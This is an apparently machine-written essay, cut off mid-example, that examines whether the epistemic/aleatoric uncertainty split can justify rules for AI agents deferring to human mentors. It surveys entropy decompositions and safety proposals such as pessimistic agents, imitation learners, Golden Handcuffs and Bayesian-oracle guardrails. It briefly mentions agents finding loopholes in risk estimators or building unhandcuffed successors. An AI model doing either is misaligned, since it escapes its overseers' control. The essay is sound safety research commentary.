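# Is the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty sound enough to ground AI deference?

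## The two kinds of uncertainty and how they are measured

A prediction can be uncertain because of chance or noise in the thing predicted (aleatoric uncertainty) or because of what the predictor does not know (epistemic uncertainty). Engineers have used this distinction for decades in studies of earthquakes and nuclear waste, and machine-learning researchers adopted it in the 2010s. Some proposals in AI safety now base a decision rule on it, under which an AI agent should hand a choice to a human or gather more information when its uncertainty is epistemic, and act on the odds when it is aleatoric.

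Two coins show the difference. The first is known to be fair. The second is bent, has never been tossed, and could favour heads or tails by any amount. A sensible forecaster gives heads a probability of 50% for both. A thousand practice tosses would leave the first forecast about where it was but move the second close to the coin's actual bias, say 73% heads. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a widely used survey, point out that an ordinary probabilistic forecast can't distinguish cases like these, because it gives only a single probability. Anyone who wants to measure epistemic uncertainty therefore needs more than the final forecast.

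### Splitting the entropy

The extra ingredient is a set of candidate models. For the bent coin, every possible bias is a candidate. The forecaster starts with a weight on each candidate. After every toss, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability that candidate assigned to the result, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The weights after seeing the data are the *posterior*. Averaging the candidates' forecasts with these weights gives the *predictive distribution*, the probabilities of the possible outcomes that the forecaster would use to bet. The posterior puts all its weight on one candidate for the fair coin and spreads it over all the candidates for the bent one.

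With a neural network, each candidate is one setting of the network's parameters, and there are too many settings to compute the posterior exactly, so practitioners approximate it. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, used dropout, switching off random parts of the network on each pass and treating the passes as draws from the posterior. A more direct method is to train several networks separately, called an *ensemble*, and treat them as the candidates, each with equal weight. Researchers dispute how well either method approximates the posterior.

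The last tool is *entropy*, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Entropy in bits is the sum of each outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign flipped. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time about 0.47 bits.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, put these pieces together in what is now the standard decomposition:

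H[p(y | x)] = E[ H[p(y | x, w)] ] + I(y; w)

Here x is the input, y the outcome, w the parameters that pick out one candidate, H the entropy, and E an average over the posterior. The left side is the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The right side splits that total into two parts. If we assume a single candidate is correct, any entropy left in its forecast must come from chance. Averaging that entropy over the candidates gives the aleatoric part. The rest of the total is the epistemic part. It equals the *mutual information*, which is how much the forecaster would learn about the parameters, on average, from seeing the outcome.

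If two equally likely models of a coin both give heads a 50% chance, their averaged prediction is 50% and the total entropy is 1 bit. Both figures stay the same if one model gives heads 90% and the other gives it 10%, but the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty changes. When the models agree, the whole bit is aleatoric. When they disagree, about 0.47 bits are aleatoric and the remaining 0.53 are epistemic.

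| Candidate models | Averaged prediction of heads | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, both at 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two models, at 90% and 10% | 50% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| The same 90% and 10% models, after one head | 82% | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Every bias from 0 to 100% equally likely | 50% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

When the models agree on 50%, there is nothing to learn about which is right, so all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. When they disagree, each model is fairly confident, which makes the aleatoric part 0.47 bits, and the other 0.53 bits are epistemic uncertainty about which model to believe. If one toss lands heads, the weights on the models shift from even to 90/10 and the epistemic part falls to 0.21 bits, while the aleatoric part doesn't change. If the next toss lands tails, the weights return to even and the epistemic part rises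 back to 0.53 bits. Data therefore reduce epistemic uncertainty on average, but not at every step.

The last row is the bent coin from the beginning. The forecaster knows nothing about its bias, yet the epistemic part is only about half of what two confident, opposed models produce. Mutual information is large when the averaged prediction is uncertain but the individual candidates are confident (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011, *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*). It measures how sharply the candidates disagree, which isn't quite the same as how little the forecaster knows.

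For predictions of a quantity, such as the distance to an object, researchers often use variance instead of entropy. Depeweg and colleagues also give this version, in which the variance of the candidates' average predictions is the epistemic part and the average of their variances is the aleatoric part. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the models at 90% and 10% have a total variance of 0.25, of which 0.16, or 64%, is epistemic. When measured in bits, the epistemic share is 53%. The share therefore depends on the measure, even when the candidates are fixed.

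### From games of chance to neural networks

"Epistemic" and "aleatory" first described two meanings of probability. Hacking (2006), in *Duality*, dates the birth of probability to the decade around 1660, when Pascal, Huygens and Leibniz were all working on it. Daston (2007), in *The History of Emergences*, an essay on Hacking's book, says the word has been ambiguous ever since, because it can mean a degree of belief (epistemic) or a frequency (aleatory). A forecast of a 70% chance of rain might mean that the meteorologists are 70% sure, or that it rained on 70% of similar days in the past, and Daston lists two other readings that people have defended. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, follows the statistician Bruno de Finetti in rejecting the frequency meaning and holding that probabilities always express belief, whatever the source of the doubt. Fowlie's example is a computer program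 that prints either 0 or 1. It may be calculating the 10,000th binary digit of pi or reading from a random source, and a person who cannot look inside is uncertain either way.

Engineers turned two meanings of a word into two parts of a quantity. Seismologists have split their hazard estimates in this way since the 1980s, according to *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*, the outline of a conference session. Analysts made the same split in the 1996 safety assessment for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear-waste repository in New Mexico. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* explains that they classed the disruptions that might strike the site over 10,000 years as aleatoric, and the many inputs they could not determine precisely as epistemic. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic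 Seismic Hazard Analysis*, guidance written for the US nuclear regulator, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) told analysts to keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart throughout.

The distinction had a practical purpose. More research can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, so separating the two helps show where research money would be useful. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) still advises that if a recognised gap in knowledge makes a decision hard, it may be worth gathering intelligence before deciding, provided there is time and the cost is bearable. The deference proposals in AI safety apply much the same reasoning to an AI agent instead of an analyst.

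*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) carefully states the definition engineers use. Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. This definition makes the boundary depend on the modeller, and people have argued about that ever since.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman credit Senge and colleagues with bringing the distinction into machine learning, in a 2014 paper on medical decisions. Kendall and Gal did much to spread it in deep learning. They opened their paper with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which an assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, and suggested that a system able to register high uncertainty might have avoided the crash. They defined epistemic uncertainty as doubt about the model that can be "explained away given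 enough data". When their networks labelled every pixel of a street scene, aleatoric uncertainty was high along the edges of objects and far from the camera, where the image is unclear. Epistemic uncertainty was high on difficult or unusual pixels, including a footpath that the network failed to mark.

That definition is narrower than the one the engineers used. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) traces the change. In the 1990s, the missing knowledge could be an expert's judgement, a variable nobody had measured, or a better type of model. Researchers later assumed that deep networks were flexible enough to represent almost any relationship. If so, the correct model is among the candidates, the only missing knowledge is which parameters to choose, and more training data will supply it. Gruber and colleagues reject the assumption because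 in many applications the data lack relevant variables or contain measurement errors. The narrower definition is also a poor fit for an agent that might turn to a human, because a person's answer often supplies knowledge that only the older definition covered.

### Deferring, asking and gathering data

An agent that has to act immediately may have no use for the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Bayesians often make this point, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede it. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, the National Academies' review of the 1997 earthquake guidance, illustrates it with a coin toss. Before the toss, the uncertainty is aleatoric. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the uncertainty is epistemic, but a rational person should accept the same bets as before. The distinction can matter only if the agent has some alternative to deciding now, and there are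 three separate alternatives.

The agent can defer by handing the decision to a human or waiting for the human's instruction. Machine learning has an old version of this called classification with a reject option. For example, a program that screens patients for sepsis might leave the hard cases to a physician. In the usual form, as Gruber and colleagues describe it, the program declines to classify a case whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, without splitting the uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Deferring is worthwhile if the human decides better than the agent would have.

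The agent can also ask a question and still make the decision itself. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the example of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili is as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but can find out by asking a Swahili speaker. An assistant can learn much of what it needs to know in the same way. If a user tells it to book a flight to San José, it must find out whether they mean the city in California or the one in Costa Rica, and no amount of general training data contains the answer.

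Gathering data is the third course, and the one for which the epistemic number is best justified. In *active learning* a program chooses which examples a human should label next, since labels cost money. Houlsby and colleagues proposed choosing the example with the highest mutual information, because mutual information equals the expected drop in the entropy of the posterior once the label arrives. With the coin models at 90% and 10%, the forecaster is evenly split between the two before the toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. After the toss, whichever way it lands, the weights on the two models are 90% and 10%, which is 0.47 bits. The drop is 0.53 bits, which matches the epistemic part in the table.

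Choosing new data by epistemic uncertainty has worked in experiments, though the early ones were small. Depeweg and colleagues compared it with choosing by total entropy on three toy problems, using networks with two layers of 20 units. It gave clearly better predictions on two of them, one where the noise varied from place to place and one that simulated movement in a random two-dimensional environment. On the third there was hardly any difference, since total and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together. *BALD-SAM* (2026) applies the same measure, mutual information, to a large image model that outlines objects with a user's help, and uses it to pick the next spot to ask about. The model has hundreds of millions of parameters, far too many for a full posterior, so the method freezes it and computes the uncertainty only for the final layer of a small added component.

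*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that information about a model's parameters need not improve the predictions its user cares about, and that the standard score for choosing data doesn't account for which inputs those predictions will concern. The score is even less suited to deciding when to defer or ask, because it is calculated only from candidate models and outcomes. It leaves out what the human knows and how harmful a mistake or how disruptive an interruption would be. When the coin lies covered under someone's hand, a forecaster who is sure it is fair has an epistemic score of zero, but could still learn the result by asking the person to lift the hand. This leaves open whether a high epistemic score is a good guide to when an agent should defer, ask, or gather data.

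## The case for deferring when epistemic uncertainty is high

The argument for deferring when epistemic uncertainty is high is that another person may be able to supply the missing information. A mentor who knows the district can tell a delivery robot which bridge has closed, but nobody can tell it how a fair coin will land. An agent that defers whenever its total uncertainty is high will call its mentor before every toss of a fair coin, even after a million tosses, whereas one that defers on epistemic uncertainty will stop calling once it has learned the coin's bias. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe the broader goal as systems that "know what they don't know".

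*The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025) applies this reasoning to language-model agents. An agent represents its belief about a proposition as a distribution over an unknown rate, and it has more reason to interact with others when the distribution is wider. It measures width by variance, which falls from about 0.083 with no evidence to about 0.0025 after 98 observations split evenly between yes and no.

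An agent could also fill gaps in its knowledge by experiment, but some experiments can't be undone. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, imagine two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell from experience which is which, so it can't safely try either, and if it ignores both it misses the high reward. A mentor who knows which action leads to high reward can show the agent.

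Kosoy (2019) gave an early proof of this kind in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, showing that an agent that occasionally delegates an action to an advisor can learn to do well despite such traps, provided that the numbers of hypotheses, states and actions are finite. *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the idea to neural networks, with a student that can ask its teacher only a fixed number of questions and uses its epistemic uncertainty to decide when to ask. However, the agents with the strongest guarantees are mathematical idealisations.

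### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that keeps a posterior over world models. Each model gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The agent ranks the models by weight and keeps the top ones until they cover a fixed share β of the posterior, say 95%. It then scores each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of the kept models predicts, and picks the plan with the best such score:

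Y = max over plans π of ( min over kept models ν of V(π, ν) )

Here V is the expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A planner this pessimistic rarely tries anything new, so the agent needs a mentor to show it good strategies. It keeps a second posterior, over the policies the mentor might be following. At each step it draws one world model and one mentor policy at random, according to their weights, and computes X, the value of that policy in that world. It defers if

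X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0,

where Z is a fresh positive random number. In other words, the agent hands over when the mentor might plausibly do much better than its own worst case, or when every plan it has might be worth nothing.

Chance alone doesn't trigger this rule. If only one world model has any weight left, Y is the best expected reward anyone could achieve in that world, so X can't exceed it, however random the world is. The agent doesn't compute mutual information, the standard epistemic score. Its rule is better suited to deference because it responds only when world models disagree in ways that affect reward.

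Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero, both with probability 1. They don't say how quickly either happens. The agent may do better than its mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward of the other, the agent ends up choosing the better one more than half the time.

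Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before and that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory:

P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

In this bound, w is the prior weight on the true world, and c is the relative weight of a rival world that behaves identically until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. Until E happens, no data can distinguish the two worlds, so the rival keeps its weight relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the rival stays among the kept models, and every plan that leads to E has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore avoids E even if no one has described E to it. The β required is very high. If c and w are both one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to plan for models covering 99.999999% of its posterior.

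### Copying the mentor where the models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, dropped rewards altogether. Their agent tries to act as a human demonstrator would, and its candidates are models of the demonstrator. It keeps a model if the model's posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, the agent uses the lowest probability that any kept model assigns, and it asks the demonstrator with whatever probability is left over:

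P(take action a) = min over kept models π of π(a)

P(ask) = θ = 1 − the sum of these minimums over all actions

Suppose the demonstrator chooses heads or tails. If the agent keeps two models and both give heads 50%, the minimum probabilities for heads and tails add up to 100%, so the agent never asks and picks at random itself. If one model gives heads 90% and the other gives it 10%, each action has a minimum of 10%, so the agent asks 80% of the time. After the demonstrator chooses heads once, the mutual information falls by more than half, but the agent keeps both models and so still asks 80% of the time. With α at 0.01, it drops the less likely model and stops asking only once the demonstrator has chosen heads three more times than tails. The rule tracks epistemic uncertainty, but it measures the sharpest disagreement among plausible models rather than the average that mutual information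 measures.

Cohen and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation with a lot of randomness. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients who like variety. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the travel agent says yes to each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop fitting. The imitator had about half a million models to choose from. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients make requests on only three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of their requests. If it had asked whenever total entropy was high, it would never have stopped asking about a client whose features all come up a third or two-thirds of the time, because each recommendation carries 3.7 bits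 of uncertainty however well the imitator knows the client.

The theorem on how often the agent asks is

E[ Σ θ³ ] ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12),

where the sum runs over all time, |A| is the number of actions and w is the prior weight on the true model of the demonstrator. Since the sum is finite, θ must shrink towards zero, and it follows that the expected number of questions in the first T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3). The bound itself is extremely loose. For the travel agency it comes to about 2 × 10^50 if all the models start with equal weight.

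A second theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − α/w that the true model never drops out. If it stays in, events that are very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator. The bound on their probability weakens over time and shrinks only with the cube of the logarithm of the event's probability under the demonstrator, so it is useful only for things the demonstrator would almost never do.

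Taking the minimum probability across models matters more when another system optimises on top of the imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a reward-seeking agent that is penalised for straying from an imitator's behaviour. Suppose one model, with 1% of the weight, gives a drastic action a 50% chance, and all the others give it zero. An imitator that averages its models gives the action a 0.5% chance, so the penalty for taking it is finite and a large enough reward will outweigh it. If the imitator takes the minimum instead, the action's probability is zero and the penalty is infinite, so no reward can outweigh it.

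### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, replaced the search for a worst case with a change to the scale of rewards. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, a large negative number. The prior is universal, meaning, roughly, that it covers every environment a computer program could generate, and a program's weight halves with each extra bit of its length. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose.

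Normally the agent follows whatever policy has the highest expected value under this prior, V*. A mentor takes over in two cases:

- V* ≤ −1, in which case a mentor acts for one step.
- At random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, in which case a mentor acts for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later.

A small probability of large losses is enough to set off the safety trigger. If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, which reaches −1 when p is 2/(L + 1), or 0.2% when L is 999. The agent doesn't try to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but the reward scale has that effect. Real rewards never fall below zero, so an expected loss can come only from wrong world models. A fair coin that pays 0 or 1 has an expected value of 0.5, so it never sets off the trigger.

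The paper has two main results. On capability, the agent's regret, meaning its shortfall against the best mentor, is sublinear. For any small ε, the number of the first T steps on which it trails the best mentor by ε or more grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). (A mentor that the agent almost never samples doesn't count.) On safety, let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event E. If

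L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

with C a fixed constant, then the optimising policy never triggers E before a mentor does. The reasoning resembles that for the 2020 agent. A short program can describe a world where E brings a reward of −L from then on, and until E happens no data can count against it. The new bound doesn't depend on how complex the real environment is, as the old one did, but each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required. Once mentors have caused E often enough, the optimising policy may cause it too.

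Over the agent's whole life, the safety trigger applies on an expected total of at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w) steps, where w is again the prior weight on the true environment. With L at 999, γ at 0.99 and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 7 million steps. The random trigger has no such limit. It applies on up to about T^(2/3) log T of the first T steps, and with γ at 0.99 the published schedule is as follows.

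| Step | Chance that a mentor's turn starts | Length of the turn | Mentor's share of steps around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 steps | 4% |

In the long run, nearly all of the mentor's work comes from a trigger that doesn't depend on uncertainty. The agent needs these mentor turns to discover good strategies it would be too pessimistic to try on its own. But they undercut the claim that an epistemic trigger saves the mentor's time, at least for this agent.

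Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge other limits. No computer can calculate the universal prior. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never reach a result beyond its mentors. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

### Blocking an action instead of calling someone

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a posterior over theories to vet an agent's actions. They picture a committee in which each member holds a different theory of the world and exactly one is right, but nobody knows which. Anyone who acts on the highest forecast of harm in the room can't underestimate the danger. Since some theories are much more plausible than others, the method consults only the leading ones, which it selects by the same α rule as the imitator. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every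 step,

P(harm under the true theory) ≤ max over kept theories of P(harm),

provided that α is smaller than δ times the prior weight on the truth. A guardrail then blocks any action for which the right-hand side is too high. They also prove a simpler bound for independent data from a fixed source, which holds once there is enough data.

This proposal doesn't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. If every theory gives an action a 10% chance of causing harm, the theories don't disagree, but the bound on the probability of harm is still 10% and the guardrail can block the action. Blocking it is surely right for safety, because an agent that runs a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of causing harm at least once. A trigger based only on epistemic uncertainty would never fire in this case.

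Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated ten-armed gambling machine that explodes if a payout is too high. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. At middling values, it performed about as well as a plain guardrail that used only the averaged forecast, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. With the test's 1,024 equally weighted theories, a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005, which is towards the overcautious end. Considering the theories separately made a proof possible, but gave no clear practical advantage over using a single averaged probability. One remedy they suggest for overcaution is bringing back a mentor to demonstrate harmless behaviour.

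*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world and answer questions about it using a posterior distribution over theories. The paper argues that several theories usually fit the same data, and that a system that doesn't represent its uncertainty over them will make overconfident predictions.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

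Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid Bayesian methods because the posterior is hard to compute. Their agent learns which of a known class of policies best matches its mentor's choices. Before acting on a policy, it measures the distance between the current situation and the nearest past situation in which the mentor chose the action the policy recommends. It asks the mentor for help if that distance is too great, and occasionally at random.

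Without further assumptions, an agent that rarely asks its mentor for help provably cannot guarantee that it will avoid catastrophe. If the possible situations divide into enough small regions, and knowing the safe action in one region doesn't help the agent find it in the next, the agent will have to guess in most of them. Its probability of causing a catastrophe then approaches 1, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, both the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, and its rate of asking go to zero.

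The number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent asks questions on about 10% of the first million steps in one dimension and 72% in ten. The 2025 follow-up by Plaut and colleagues extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward, in worlds with irreversible actions and infinitely many states.

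This agent has no posterior and doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. But noise in the outcomes doesn't affect its distance measure, which depends on where the mentor has already given guidance. So an agent can get much of the benefit of the epistemic trigger without making the distinction. The method is still far from practical for large networks, because its running time grows with the number of policies it compares, and that number can be exponential in the complexity of the policy class.

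### What the guarantees assume

All the Bayesian guarantees require the prior to give the truth some weight. If it gives none, the posterior tends to settle on whichever theories come closest, and their agreement can be misleading. For example, a mentor might strictly alternate between heads and tails while the imitator's models are all coins of fixed bias. The posterior then settles near 50%, the models agree, and the imitator stops asking, even though the mentor's next choice is completely predictable. Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption is unrealistic in many settings, since no computational model will match a person exactly. The universal prior satisfies the assumption for any computable world, but it can't itself be computed. For a trained neural network, nobody can show that any setting of the parameters matches the world, and Gruber and colleagues give good reasons to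 doubt that one does.

The proofs for the three mentor-calling agents also assume an exact posterior. Errors matter because the protection often comes from theories with very little weight. Suppose a designer trains an ensemble of five networks and, optimistically, each is a fair draw from the posterior. A theory with 1% of the weight will be missing from all five 95% of the time. Bengio and colleagues list approximation error as an open problem and also worry that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the network that estimates its risk. Ebtekar and Cohen are more hopeful, citing research suggesting that deep networks succeed because they approximate universal prediction. Even if that is right, it would not show that networks get the small weights right. An ordinary trained network currently meets neither the condition on the prior nor the one on the posterior.

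Designers must also set α or L correctly without knowing what the right value depends on, such as the prior weight on the true model.

Finally, the mentor must be competent and available, and training the network cannot ensure either. It must be able to offer a safe action immediately in whatever situation the agent has created, though the mentor need not recognise every catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no such mentor exists for it.

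Even a good mentor may not know what the agent is missing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) classes uncertainty about what a user's unclear instruction means as aleatoric, though the user can easily resolve it. Uncertainty about an obscure fact is epistemic because the agent lacks knowledge, but the user may not know the fact either. Under these labels, an agent that defers when epistemic uncertainty is high would ask the user about the fact but not about the instruction.

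## The view that the boundary depends on the modeller and on what data can be had

People who measure the same uncertainty can give it opposite labels. One method for language models estimates how much the entropy of an answer would fall, on average, if the user clarified an unclear question. Its designers called this quantity aleatoric because the uncertainty comes from the question, not the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) calls it epistemic because the user can remove the uncertainty by clarifying the question.

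Under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, one modeller can call an uncertainty epistemic and another can call it aleatoric, and both can be right if they have different plans for reducing it. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a critique of the distinction as applied to language-model agents, summarises Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's conclusion that the choice of label is ultimately subjective and serves to tell other people which uncertainties the modeller means to reduce.

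*Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of fluid-induced seismicity* (2017) applies this view to earthquakes caused by pumping fluid underground. In principle, someone who knew the exact physics and the state of the rock could predict each earthquake. Nobody does, so the paper treats the earthquakes as chance events whose rate depends on unknown parameters, and treats only the parameters as something to learn. It says the modeller has a duty to decide which uncertainties can be reduced.

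This is a problem for a rule under which an agent defers when its uncertainty is epistemic. If the label "epistemic" records a decision about what to investigate, it can't also be the reason for that decision. How serious the problem is depends on what moves the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

### What moves the boundary

Recording something new about each case can move the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Gruber and colleagues use the example of a die. The next roll is pure chance to someone who records only the results, but it would involve no chance for someone who could measure the die's starting position and every rotation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes of objects that overlap when a program measures one feature and separate cleanly when it measures two.

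Gruber and colleagues also give the arithmetic. If Z is a feature that nobody recorded, then

Var(Y | x) = E[ Var(Y | x, Z) ] + E[ (E(Y | x, Z) − E(Y | x))² ]

The left side is the variance that looks like chance to someone who sees only x. The first term on the right is the variance that would remain, on average, if Z were known. The second is the part that comes only from not knowing Z.

Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time, the other half land heads 10% of the time, and a small mark shows which is which. A forecaster who ignores the marks draws a new coin for every toss. Heads come up half the time, the variance is 0.25, and further tosses don't reduce it, so all of it looks aleatoric. A forecaster who reads the marks faces a variance of only 0.09, because the other 0.16 came from not knowing each coin's type. If the first forecaster instead kept tossing a single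 coin from the bag, they would soon learn its type from the results, and the same 0.16 would count as epistemic.

A missing feature can also make the aleatoric figure too low for some cases. Suppose two people each measured half the training examples, with error variances of 1 and 9. A model trained without a record of who measured which example will estimate a variance of 5 for all of them. An agent relying on that figure would be too cautious about the more reliable person's measurements and too confident about the other's.

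The boundary also moves when the modeller allows a richer type of model, even if the inputs stay the same. Kirchhof and colleagues discuss fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. Suppose y is exactly x² for x between −1 and 1. The best straight line is flat, at a height of one-third, and its typical error stays at about 0.3 however much data the modeller collects. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because more data will not reduce it as long as the model is a straight line. Others reserve "aleatoric" for what no model could predict from the inputs, and in this example there is no such error. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count doubt about the right type of model as epistemic. So do Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, because a wider class of models would reduce it.

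Under mutual information, the error counts as aleatoric because the posterior settles on one straight line, much as the imitator's coin models settled near 50% for the alternating mentor. An agent that asks for help only when mutual information is high would stop asking about the error, even though fitting a curve instead of a line would remove it entirely.

Someone might object that the modeller changed the problem in all these cases, so it is no surprise that the uncertainty changed too. Kirchhof and colleagues chose a conversation as their main example partly to avoid this objection. A chatbot's input is the text of the conversation so far. When the chatbot asks a follow-up question, the text gets longer, but the set of possible inputs is still all strings up to some length, and the user still wants the same answer.

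A user might ask when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. From those words alone, even a perfect model couldn't tell which country's release date the user wants, which makes the uncertainty aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask, which makes the uncertainty epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues apply an answer that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen gave for engineering models built in stages. The uncertainty is epistemic until the chatbot decides to stop asking, and aleatoric from then on. If the chatbot later thinks of another question, "the character of the aleatory uncertainty 'transforms' into epistemic uncertainty". The classification therefore changes with the chatbot's plans, even if nothing about the film or the user has changed.

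No trigger can use the distinction in this form. "Ask when the uncertainty is epistemic" would mean "ask when you intend to ask".

### Seven definitions in use

Kirchhof and colleagues sort the definitions in the literature into seven schools. The last column of the table applies each school's definition to the straight line, assuming the modeller has fitted it to plenty of data from the curve.

| School | Main idea | The straight line's error |
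|---|---|---|
| Number of models | Epistemic uncertainty is how many models the learner still believes fit the data | Not epistemic, since one line is left |
| Disagreement | Epistemic uncertainty is how much the plausible models disagree about the output | Not epistemic, since the remaining lines agree |
| Density | Epistemic uncertainty is high far from the training examples and low among them | Low epistemic uncertainty within the range of the data |
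| Leftover | Epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part | Depends on how the modeller estimates the aleatoric part |
| Best model in the class | Aleatoric uncertainty is the risk that the best model of the chosen type would still have with infinite data | Aleatoric |
| Variation in the data | Aleatoric uncertainty is the variance of the outcome at each input, leaving out errors from too simple a model | Not aleatoric |
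| Practitioner's label | The words tell others which uncertainties the practitioner intends to reduce | Epistemic if the practitioner plans to try a curve |

The schools can disagree even when the model type is correct. Suppose a learner has ruled out every model of a coin except two, one in which it always lands heads and one in which it always lands tails. The school that measures epistemic uncertainty by disagreement between models would put it at one bit, the maximum. The school that counts the remaining models would put it close to zero. For the school that uses density, it depends on how much training data lies near the case in question. An agent that defers when its models disagree would call someone immediately, whereas one that counts models might carry on.

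*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a version of the critique on the blog of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lists two further schools, which sort uncertainties by their source or by the task at hand. Kirchhof and colleagues would still keep "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as a rough guide to what a method is for. They ask only that anyone who uses the terms define them.

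### A bit that no training data can remove

Having several definitions need not be a problem if researchers state which one they are using. But Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that two definitions researchers routinely use together contradict each other, which is a more serious problem. One defines epistemic uncertainty as mutual information, and the other, which Kendall and Gal helped make standard, defines it as the uncertainty that more training data would remove.

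Young's counterexample has two possible inputs, X=0 and X=1, and a hidden bit J that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At X=0, each label is a new fair coin flip, independent of J. At X=1, the label equals J. The learner trains only on data from X=0 and has to predict the label at X=1.

Suppose a box has two buttons. The left button shows a new random digit, 0 or 1, at every press. The right button always shows the same digit, which the factory picked at random when it made the box. A learner has watched someone press the left button a million times and must now predict what the right button will show.

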